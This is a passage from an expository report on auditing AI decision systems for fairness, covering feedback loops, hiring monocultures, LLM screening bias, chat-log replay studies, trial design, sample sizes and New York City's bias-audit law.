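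*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compared lending policies after each had changed its own population of borrowers. It showed that giving fairness more weight could reduce the lender's losses without making the result less fair, provided that accepting borrowers at the lender's break-even point made them less costly to the lender than rejecting them did.

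But when they measured the lender's loss by its prediction errors, some of the improvement could come from borrowers becoming less qualified, because people who will almost certainly default are easy to predict, as in the coin example. An audit should therefore measure borrowers' outcomes and not rely on the lender's error rate.

### Simulating the long run

Liu and colleagues looked at one round of lending. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* is a set of software components for simulating many rounds of decisions. The user specifies a starting population, a decision rule and how people change after each decision. *Fairness is not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) used it to study loans, college admissions and the allocation of attention.

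A simulation can reveal disparities that don't appear in any single round. Suppose that in the first year a lender approves 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year it approves 60%. The equal opportunity gap is zero in both years. But if group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 50 in the second, while group B has 50 and then 100, the lender's approval rate for these applicants over the two years is 73% in group A and 67% in group B.

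Simulations can also track who leaves the applicant pool. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulated loan applicants who could stop applying after repeated unjust denials or after seeing what happened to others. A small example for the hospital group shows how this works. Suppose each applicant group starts with 100 people who apply for temporary posts every year, and the screener invites 50% of group A and 40% of group B. Each year, a fifth of those rejected give up for good, everyone else applies again, and nobody new joins.

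The impact ratio is 0.8 every year, but by the sixth year only 53 people from group B still apply, compared with 59 from group A. Group B then gets 0.72 interviews for each one that group A gets. If two-fifths of rejected people give up, that figure falls to 0.62. The hospital group cannot tell from the simulation which figure to expect, because the share who give up is an assumption. Since the result depends on that share, it is worth measuring, for example by following up with rejected applicants.

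### Identifying the loops in real data

The evidence on both loops so far comes from laboratory training runs, mathematical models and simulations. Some of these used real credit scores or biographies, but none traced a disparity among real applicants, patients or borrowers through a complete loop. The field experiments by Avery and colleagues measured one step, the effect of AI assessment on who applies, but not how that effect carries into the training of a later model.

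Dated snapshots are the easiest evidence to collect. The hospital group should keep a copy of its records from before it introduced a screener, along with every later version of the data and the model. It can test each new screener on the same old applications, using labels from people who did not see a model's score. This avoids the false reassurance that Wyllie and colleagues found. To measure data feedback directly, it can train two copies of a model on equal amounts of data, one including records that a model influenced and one excluding them, and compare the gaps in their decisions.

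That comparison requires provenance labels, which show where each piece of data came from. For a job application, they should record whether a person or a model wrote the CV, which version of the screener scored it, and whether the recruiter saw the score. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers started watermarking their translation system's output because they worried that later versions would learn from it. Adding such labels is much harder once human and model text are mixed.

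Snapshots and labels cannot show what applicants would have done without the model. For this, the hospital group could compare hospitals that use the screener with hospitals that do not. If group B's share of applicants fell from 40% to 34% where the screener was in use, and from 40% to 38% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be

(34 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −4 percentage points

This is a fair estimate only if the two sets of hospitals would otherwise have changed in the same way. Randomly choosing which hospitals start first makes that more likely. The hospitals should also recruit from separate areas, because a nurse discouraged by one hospital may stop applying to its neighbour too, which would make the effect look smaller.

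The hospital group could separate the two loops by adding a third set of hospitals. Suppose it measures the equal opportunity gap at every hospital over three years, using the same independent judgement of who is qualified.

| Hospitals | Change in the gap | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No screener | +1 point | Outside trends |
| Screener that never changes | +3 points | Outside trends and people's reactions |
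| Screener retrained every year on new records | +7 points | Outside trends, people's reactions and data feedback |

People's reactions to the fixed screener would account for 2 points and retraining for another 4, including any further reactions to the retrained screener. The baseline for the two sets with a screener must come from just after its introduction, or its immediate effect would be mixed with the effects of the feedback loops.

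Such a study would be slow. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that data on long-term effects take correspondingly long to collect, and that the world may change in the meantime. The study would also need many hospitals, because even with thousands of applications, six hospitals would put only two in each set.

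## Measuring the effect of many employers using similar models

A nurse whom the hospital group rejects can apply elsewhere, which limits the harm from one screener's mistakes. This protection weakens if other employers use the same screener or one that judges applicants similarly. Researchers call the use of the same or similar models by many decision-makers a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Few researchers have had the data to measure its effects, because they need to follow the same applicants across employers.

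### Why separate audits miss the harm

Suppose the same people apply to five employers, and each employer rejects half of them.

| How the employers decide | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 50% | 3% |
| With the same model | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who examined each employer separately would find no difference between the two rows, and every employer could have an impact ratio of 1. But with a shared model, half of the applicants get no interview anywhere. These applicants may not share a race, gender or age, so comparing groups might not reveal the problem either.

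Systemic rejection is the rejection of one person by every decision-maker to whom that person applies. Some people will be this unlucky by chance, so a tester needs a baseline. If decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of systemic rejection is the product of the rejection rates at the positions they apply for. Someone who applies for three jobs that reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants has a chance of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. For a group of people who each apply for k positions,

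excess systemic rejection = share rejected everywhere − average over applicants of (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rejection rates at the positions that each applicant chose.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor could not veto the findings.

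The system assessed applicants using up to 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. It was not a language model and did not read CVs. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues could not see whom the employers hired. They treat the other 42% as rejected because a position had about 2,400 applicants on average and employers were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended.

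### How pooling hid disparities

Earlier research by pymetrics staff pooled all positions and found no impact ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The last column shows the results after correcting for multiple tests.

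| Group | Recommended, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 |

The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions tested, or 17.6% before the correction. Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to these positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320 in the positions where the models had an adverse impact on them.

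Pooling can hide a disparity when gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that they found roughly this pattern. The table above gives this explanation only limited support, because large gaps against white applicants were very rare.

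A pooled ratio can also look better because the groups apply for different jobs, even if every gap favours the same group:

| Position | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 20 of 50 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 60 of 100 (60%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 0.90 |

The ratio is below 0.8 for both positions, but the pooled ratio is 0.90 because most of group B applied for the job that was easier to get. The vendor's data could contain some of each pattern, along with many positions where the gap was small.

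US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so the separate results are the relevant ones for an employer. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires bias audits, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers. An employer could therefore buy a tool that passed its audit but has a serious gap for the job the employer wants to fill.

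The true number of affected positions may be higher. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers excluded any position with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

### Rejected from every position

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among the 522 who applied for ten, the figure was 4%, or about 21 people. If every position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications.

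Identical models explain little of this excess. Although 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Shared input probably matters more, because the vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect every application a person made during that time.

Some of the excess could also reflect real differences in how well people suited the jobs. Suppose half of the applicants had a 67% chance of rejection at each position and the other half had a 17% chance. Even if four employers decided independently, 10% of applicants would then be rejected by all four, which matches the data. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they could not test this explanation.

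The people who keep applying may also be unusual. If everyone stopped after their first success, anyone with ten applications would have been rejected at least nine times, even if employers made their decisions independently.

A simulation avoids this last problem because it does not depend on when people stop applying. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, so no one was rejected by all of them. However, a real applicant could not apply for 495 jobs across different countries and professions.

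The researchers then limited each person to a more plausible set of models, averaging 145, which included the models they had actually faced and any that shared an applicant with one of them. Applicants needed 25 applications drawn from this set to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. The figure of 25 is fragile because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, but the gap between 25 and ten suggests that the correlation does not result only from who keeps applying.

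These figures cover only jobs in the vendor's system. About 84% of people applied for only one position through pymetrics, and someone it rejected ten times may have found work with an employer that did not use it.

### Would human employers look independent?

To check whether the excess was specific to algorithms, Bommasani and colleagues analysed data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), a correspondence audit that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. In these data, systemic rejection was close to the baseline. For example, of the 124 "applicants" with ten applications, 3.2% got no callback, compared with an expected 6.4%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

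That conclusion is weak, because the outcomes of the fictitious applications would probably have looked independent however the employers made their decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as one person's if they shared a name and traits such as age group, clubs and pronouns. These details barely affected callbacks. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and the research network J-PAL reports a drop of 0.6 points for applicants over 40 and no significant effect of clubs or gender-neutral pronouns. Kline and colleagues chose the other details to make the applications equally appealing, so no "applicant" was consistently strong or weak in the way real people are.

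The test could miss a racial bias that every employer shared. Suppose every employer called back 25% of one group and 23% of the other. After ten applications, 6.5% of people would have no callback, compared with a baseline of 6.4%. That difference is too small to detect with 124 applicants. The data suggest that employers had no strong shared reaction to particular names, but they cannot show whether human recruiters agree about real candidates. Researchers could test this by giving the same varied set of real CVs to recruiters at several companies.

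### Language models that make similar choices

Employers may reject many of the same applicants even if they choose language models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 real CVs for 30 job descriptions. In their simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' decisions were independent.

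Using different models therefore removed most of the systemic rejection, but much less than it would have if the models' rejections had been independent. Some of the remaining 20% may have been people whose experience did not suit the job.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate good judgement from shared error by subtracting human ratings from the models' ratings. The resulting differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies, and the correlation was higher among more accurate models. But this method can create a correlation by itself, because it subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings. If two models made independent errors and the human rating was as noisy as the models' ratings, the correlation would still be 0.5.

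Their results on multiple-choice exams avoid this problem. On one set of questions with four options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The models share some mistakes, but exam questions are weak evidence of which applicants those mistakes affect.

### What post-training does to agreement

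Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked whether post-training makes models more alike. They compared ten open models, each from a different developer, with their base versions. Each prompt contained a vacancy and two short candidate profiles, and the model had to choose one candidate. The researchers wrote 760 prompts across 76 occupations. They then made eight versions of one candidate in each prompt, using names to signal race and gender and a graduation date to signal an age of at most 35 or at least 45. Every model judged each version 20 times, with the order of the candidates reversed in half of the runs.

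Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic exclusion, all candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If each model were equally likely to prefer either candidate, independently of the others, about 1% of candidates would meet this definition. If all ten models were identical, the figure would be about 50%, since one candidate in each pair has to lose. Post-training made the models agree much more often than independent models would, but they still often disagreed.

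The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. The ratio of the highest exclusion rate to the lowest fell from 2.9 to 1.8 because exclusion rose for all groups. Age accounted for most of the differences after post-training. On average, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

Post-training made models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older candidate than their base versions, with eight of the ten models becoming less likely to do so. After post-training, all ten penalised older candidates, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. In Olmo 3, the one model with published intermediate versions, the penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and later stages barely changed it. The profiles listed only one job title, so the models may have treated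 an early graduation date as a sign of slow progress. That would still be a penalty for age, since the rest of the profile was the same.

### Shared bias and shared judgement

To find out why the models agreed more, Bone and colleagues calculated two correlations for every pair of models:

- **Bias correlation.** For each prompt, subtract the model's rate of choosing the young white man from its rate of choosing each other version of the same candidate. Then check whether two models favour and penalise the same versions.
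- **Residual correlation.** Average the model's rate of choosing the candidate over all eight versions, which removes the effect of identity. Then check whether two models prefer the same candidates.

Post-training raised the average bias correlation by 0.09 and the average residual correlation by 0.38. Most of the increase in agreement between models therefore came from the rest of the profile. Bone and colleagues attribute this to models getting better at choosing the stronger candidate.

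This is plausible, but the residual correlation would also rise if models all favoured famous universities or fashionable skills. The researchers measured fit by how closely the wording of a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. Together these explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. The match therefore mattered more after post-training, but most of the agreement between models could still reflect either merit or a shared mistake. Introducing known differences in qualifications, as Castleman and colleagues did in their single-model tests, would help to distinguish the two.

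The 17.3% figure is also not an estimate for a real labour market, because all ten models compared the candidate with the same rival for the same job, whereas a real applicant faces different rivals at each employer. The figure also depends heavily on the prompt. When models instead rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, systemic exclusion across the different groups was below 1% for base models and between 47% and 55% after post-training. As in the comparisons between candidates, exclusion rose after post-training and older candidates did worse.

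### Do fewer people get jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that warnings about systemic rejection focus too much on who passes a screen and too little on who gets a job. Suppose two firms have one job each and share a ranking of Ana, Ben and Carl, in that order. One firm hires Ana, and the other then hires Ben, even though the first rejected him. Carl is left without work, but one of the three would have been even if the firms had used different rankings.

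The same reasoning applies to a larger market. Suppose 100 people apply to four employers, and each employer interviews 25 people and hires five.

| | Interviewed at least once | Rejected everywhere without an interview | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 25 | 75 | 20 |
| Independent rankings | About 68 | About 32 | 20 |

A shared ranking more than doubles systemic rejection at the screening stage without reducing the number of people hired. Hedden and Raghavan allow one exception, when firms all pursue the same few candidates and leave some jobs unfilled. They also accept that an interview can give an applicant confidence and practice, but consider this a small benefit to someone who does not get the job.

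Kim and colleagues found some advantages to monoculture when they simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more, because the strongest applicants received several offers and could choose. Applying for all 30 jobs instead of one made applicants about twice as likely to be hired when firms shared a model, and seven times as likely when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore reduced the advantage of having time to send many applications. But it also made firms less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest.

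Whether monoculture is worse for a particular group depends on the biases of the available models. Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared model could shut out a whole group if it ranked every member of the group last, while a mixture of models might not. If no model ranked the whole group last, only a mixture could shut out every member, and only by bad luck. Real biases are usually less extreme. When employers' models have different biases, an applicant who is disadvantaged at one employer may be favored at another. But the ten models tested by Bone and colleagues were all biased against older applicants, so a mixture of them would give those applicants little relief.

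Another worry is that a shared model will reject the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any good algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that a fixed mixture of models can also keep rejecting the same person. The first point is a weaker defence of systems like pymetrics's, which reused old game results for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment itself makes employers less likely to offer an interview, so how long people are out of work matters even if the number of jobs is fixed.

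Hedden and Raghavan do accept two objections to monoculture. Several independent models together can contain more information about candidates than one model does, so sharing a model may lead to worse hires. Combining them all into one model could solve this, but might be too expensive. The objection they find most compelling is that a shared model explores too little, so the lock-in that can affect one agent's notes would affect every employer at once. In their simulations, people who shared one set of results identified the better of two options less often than people divided into groups with separate results.

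Their argument shows that monoculture need not leave more people without work. It does not establish who goes without work or for how long, and neither the pymetrics records nor the language model experiments include that information.

### What a cross-employer measurement must record

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| One pseudonymous ID per applicant across all employers | To count how often the same person is rejected |
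| Every application and its date, including those to employers without the model | To detect people who stop after a success or find work elsewhere |
| Vendor, model version and any underlying language model | To distinguish a shared model from different models that agree |
| The CV, game results or other input, and when the applicant supplied it | To find rejections caused by reusing the same information |
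| Score, cutoff, and whether the model rated, compared or ranked people | To reproduce each employer's decision |
| Number of applicants and places for each position | To calculate the chance baseline and check whether employers filled their places |
| Group membership, with results for each position | To find disparities that pooling hides |
| An independent judgement of whether the applicant was qualified | To separate shared mistakes from agreement about merit |
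| Interviews, job offers and time out of work | To find out whether rejection by the models affected employment |

Roy and colleagues found that models use the same scale differently, so scores alone are not enough to tell whether employers would make the same decision. Two employers could give an applicant the same score and make opposite decisions.

No single employer can collect all of this. Vendors already hold many of the scores, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators use their investigative powers to obtain them. They also suggest using existing surveys to monitor unemployment and the length of job searches where privacy rules prevent linking individual records. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screen, much like the hospital group's interview lottery.

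The hospital group could start by asking its vendor about nurses who also applied to other hospitals that use the vendor's models. The vendor could compare how many of these nurses the models rejected everywhere with how many would have been rejected everywhere if the decisions had been independent.

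## Measuring live systems with logs, trials and incomplete group data

A company that runs a live system can study it directly, because it stores the requests people send and decides who gets access. Its usage logs show how the system answers real requests, and trials can show how those answers affect people. Both are hard to analyse by group because companies often do not know their users' race, gender or age.

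### Replaying real requests under different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, used chat logs to test how a user's name affects a model's answers. The researchers took 1.1 million first messages that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, resubmitted each one to a model under different user names, and compared the answers. They used only first messages because a user's later ones depend on the model's earlier replies. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats.

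To protect users' privacy, the researchers designed and checked the method on two public collections of chats, which human raters could also read. GPT-4o read the private chats, and the researchers saw only statistics and short descriptions. GPT-4o sorted messages into 66 tasks, such as debugging code or writing a cover letter. These tasks covered about a third of all messages.

GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers, one for a woman's name and one for a man's, and labeled whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. At first, the researchers told it which answer went to which group, and it labeled almost any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem.

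Models also vary their answers by chance, so the score subtracts the pairs that fit the stereotype in reverse:

harmful stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

In an example from the conference version by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), a user asks for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects to Anthony 5% of the time and to Ashley about half the time. If one response to each name were drawn at random, the pair would fit the stereotype (education for Ashley, engineering for Anthony) about 47.5% of the time and reverse it 2.5% of the time, for a net rate of 45%. If both names had a 50% chance of getting education projects, each kind of pair would occur 25% of the time, for a net rate of zero. Changing "5" to "some" in the request removed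 the difference between the names, so a single prompt is weak evidence either way.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful gender stereotypes in random chats | Below 0.1% of pairs |
| The same measure for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model | Above 2% |
| The same measure for the other five models | Below 1% in every task |
| Quality of answers, such as accuracy and clarity | No significant difference by gender or race |
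| Models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training | Bias roughly 3 to 12 times as large |

The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-3.5 Turbo also stayed below 0.1% in random chats. The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender, because GPT-4o agreed less often with the human raters:

| Stereotype | Correlation with average human rating | Agreement on direction |
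|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 90% |
| Black and white names | 0.76 | 74% |
| Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |

Disagreement on direction matters little when both ratings are close to zero. Still, GPT-4o generally detected harmful racial stereotypes less often than gender ones, and this may be partly because it missed some racial ones.

Across tasks, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. Outside researchers could reproduce the profile through OpenAI's API but could not fully reproduce the memory, so an audit using profiles would probably have underestimated the bias that users of the memory feature encountered.

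### From a biased answer to a lost opportunity

The overall rate weights every request equally, so a question about code counts as much as one about a career. It also depends on GPT-4o detecting a stereotype in a single pair of answers. A rater reading one pair might not notice a salary gap like those Born and colleagues found, especially if the figures also varied by chance. A developer looking for this kind of gap should extract the dollar figures from thousands of replayed salary requests and compare the averages.

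Replaying a message also keeps its wording and topic the same, so it cannot detect bias against the way a group writes or the subjects its members ask about. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they cannot determine the real-world effects of different answers. Researchers could rarely tell from the chat log whether Ashley ignored the education projects and asked again or chose one for a course.

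OpenAI announced in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that the method had become part of its standard evaluations. Its later system cards report a narrower test on selected prompts. A fixed set of prompts makes models easier to compare but could miss a bias that appears only in newer uses. Repeating the full study on recent messages would cover those uses too.

The hospital group could use its own logs in a similar way by running a new screener in the background. The screener would score every real application, but recruiters would not see the scores. The group could then compare the nurses the screener would have invited with those the recruiters invited. This measures the selection gap in a real applicant pool without affecting anyone's chances. The group would still need a trial to learn how recruiters would react to the scores.

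### Randomising access

In the simplest trial, a company randomly decides which people or cases the system handles and compares outcomes by group. The company counts everyone in their assigned arm, even if a recruiter ignores the system's advice, because removing those cases could make the two arms differ in other ways.

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI agent received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans and reported gender discrimination about half as often.

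The second result is encouraging, but it measures only how applicants felt they were treated. To test whether the agent changed who got jobs, one would subtract the gap in offers between women and men in the human arm from the same gap in the AI arm. The earlier field experiments by Avery and colleagues did analyse women and men separately.

A company that cannot withhold a system permanently could introduce it site by site in random order. But a site that already has the system is a poor comparison for later sites if its effects are still growing. Suppose a screener widens the gap at each hospital by 1 point in its first year and by a total of 3 points by its second, and that hospital X starts in 2027 and hospital Y in 2028. From 2027 to 2028, the screener adds 2 points to the gap at X and 1 point at Y, so comparing Y with X would make it appear to narrow the gap by 1 point.

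| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at X | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Gap at Y | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Between 2027 and 2028, the gap grew by 1 point at Y and 2 points at X. Comparing Y with X would make it look as if the screener reduced Y's gap by 1 point, although it increased the gap at both hospitals. The analyst should compare hospitals that have just started using the screener only with hospitals that have not started yet.

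### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

Randomising individuals assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Competition for a fixed number of places breaks this assumption, a problem called interference. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for 20 interviews, and an assistant that improves CVs makes its users three times as likely to be selected. Each extra interview that goes to a user leaves one fewer for the applicants without the assistant.

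| Who gets the assistant | Selection rate with it | Selection rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20% |
| A random half | 30% | 10% |
| Everyone | 20% | – |

A trial on half of the applicants would show an advantage of 20 percentage points, but giving everyone the assistant would create no extra interviews. Similarly, if the number of jobs was limited, some of the additional offers in the voice interview trial could have displaced offers to applicants interviewed by humans.

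Interference can also hide a disparity. Suppose the assistant helps users from both groups equally, and the employer makes it available to everyone. If the groups are the same size, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B use it, about 24% of A and 16% of B get interviews, an impact ratio of 0.69. A trial that compared users with non-users in each group would show the same benefit for both groups but not the gap in interview rates.

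The remedy is to randomise whole markets, such as cities whose residents rarely apply for jobs elsewhere. The researcher provides the assistant in some markets and compares the gap between groups there with the gap in the other markets. Varying the share of people who get the assistant from market to market would also show how much users gain at other people's expense.

Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used this second design in a 2013 study of job counselling for young graduates in France. They randomly varied the share of job seekers offered counselling across 235 areas and found that some of the benefit came at the expense of job seekers who were not offered it. The programme did not involve AI, but an assistant that helps people apply for the same jobs could have a similar effect.

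### How many people a study needs

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size,

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | About 385 |
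| 20% and 16% | 0.8 | About 1,400 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | About 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 0.9 | About 13,500 |

The first three rows have the same impact ratio, but detecting the disparity in the third takes more than eight times as many people as in the first. An employer that selects few applicants can therefore have a serious disparity for years without enough data to detect it. With 600 applicants per group and about 20% of them invited, the hospital group could reliably detect a gap of about 6.5 percentage points after a year, but not a smaller one.

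Detecting a difference between groups takes more people in total when the groups are unequal in size. Detecting the difference between 10% and 8% takes about 6,400 people if the groups are equal, but about 16,400 if one group makes up only a tenth of applicants.

Measuring a system's effect on the gap between two groups takes even more people, because the estimate depends on four selection rates, one for each group with and without the system. Suppose both groups have a 10% selection rate without the system, and the system lowers one group's rate to 8%. A trial would need about 6,700 people per rate to detect this change, or about 27,000 in all.

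Randomising whole markets raises the required sample size again, since people in the same market face the same local conditions. If 40 cities each have 500 applicants and the correlation between outcomes in the same city is only 0.01, those 20,000 people provide about as much information on the selection rate as 3,300 independent ones. Adding cities improves the estimate much more than adding applicants in the same cities.

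### When nobody recorded the group

All of these calculations require knowing each person's group, but applicants can decline to disclose it, as most did for race in the vendor dataset from 156 employers. Results for those who did disclose it may be misleading if people who expect discrimination are less willing to answer.

Analysts often infer the missing information. First names are a rough guide to gender, and graduation dates to age. For race, a common US method combines a person's surname with their address:

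chance of group, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with that surname who are in the group) × (share of the group that lives in the area)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains 2% of the region's Black residents and 1% of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each race gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.4), or 75%. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

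Errors in these estimates can make a gap look smaller. Suppose an employer selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B. Of every 100 people whom the analyst labels A, 80 really belong to A, and of every 100 labelled B, 70 really belong to B. If the mistakes are otherwise unrelated to selection, the two labels have these selection rates:

labelled A: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%

labelled B: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 30% = 33%

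The apparent gap is 5 points instead of 10, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.87. The employer would appear to be above the 0.8 warning level only because the labels were poor. In general,

apparent gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are correct + share of B labels that are correct − 1)

An analyst who knows the two shares can reverse the calculation: 5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 10.

The errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose each group has 100 people, and half of group B lives in neighbourhoods where everyone belongs to B. The screener penalises those addresses, selecting 20% of the people there and 40% of everyone else. The true selection rates are 40% for A and 30% for B. But an analyst who labels people by neighbourhood would put the other half of group B in group A and report rates of 40% and 20%, doubling the gap.

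Weighting people by their group probabilities, instead of assigning each person to one group, gives the correct 10-point gap in the second example. Each person outside the mainly B neighbourhoods counts as one-third B and two-thirds A. But in the first example, weighting would shrink the apparent gap further, from 5 points to about 2.5 if there were equal numbers of each label. The analyst usually does not know whether the screener responds to group membership itself or to the name and address used to infer it, and the right correction depends on which it is.

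Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues compared these approaches on mortgage applications in 2019, using location to infer race. Assigning people to their most likely group generally overstated the disparity, and how much depended heavily on the cutoff. An auditor should therefore ask a random sample of applicants for their group, compare their answers with the inferred labels, and check whether mistakes are more common among people the screener rejected. A separate organisation could hold the answers so that recruiters never see them.

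### New York's bias audits

Outside researchers can do little of this without an employer's or vendor's records. Some laws now require companies to measure or disclose parts of what their systems do.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit of them every year, publish it and notify candidates that they use such tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the US. The city's rules require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Under city guidance, auditors may not infer a person's sex, race or ethnicity.

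The audits do not have to cover age or disability, so they could miss an age penalty like the one Bone and colleagues found. They also do not have to measure who was qualified, and the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a discrimination claim.

The larger problem has been getting employers to publish anything. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. An employer can decide that its tool influences decisions too little for the law to cover it, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

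DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years and that its helpline correctly routed just three of 12 test calls. A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants may not know that a tool screened them. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), makes the same point.

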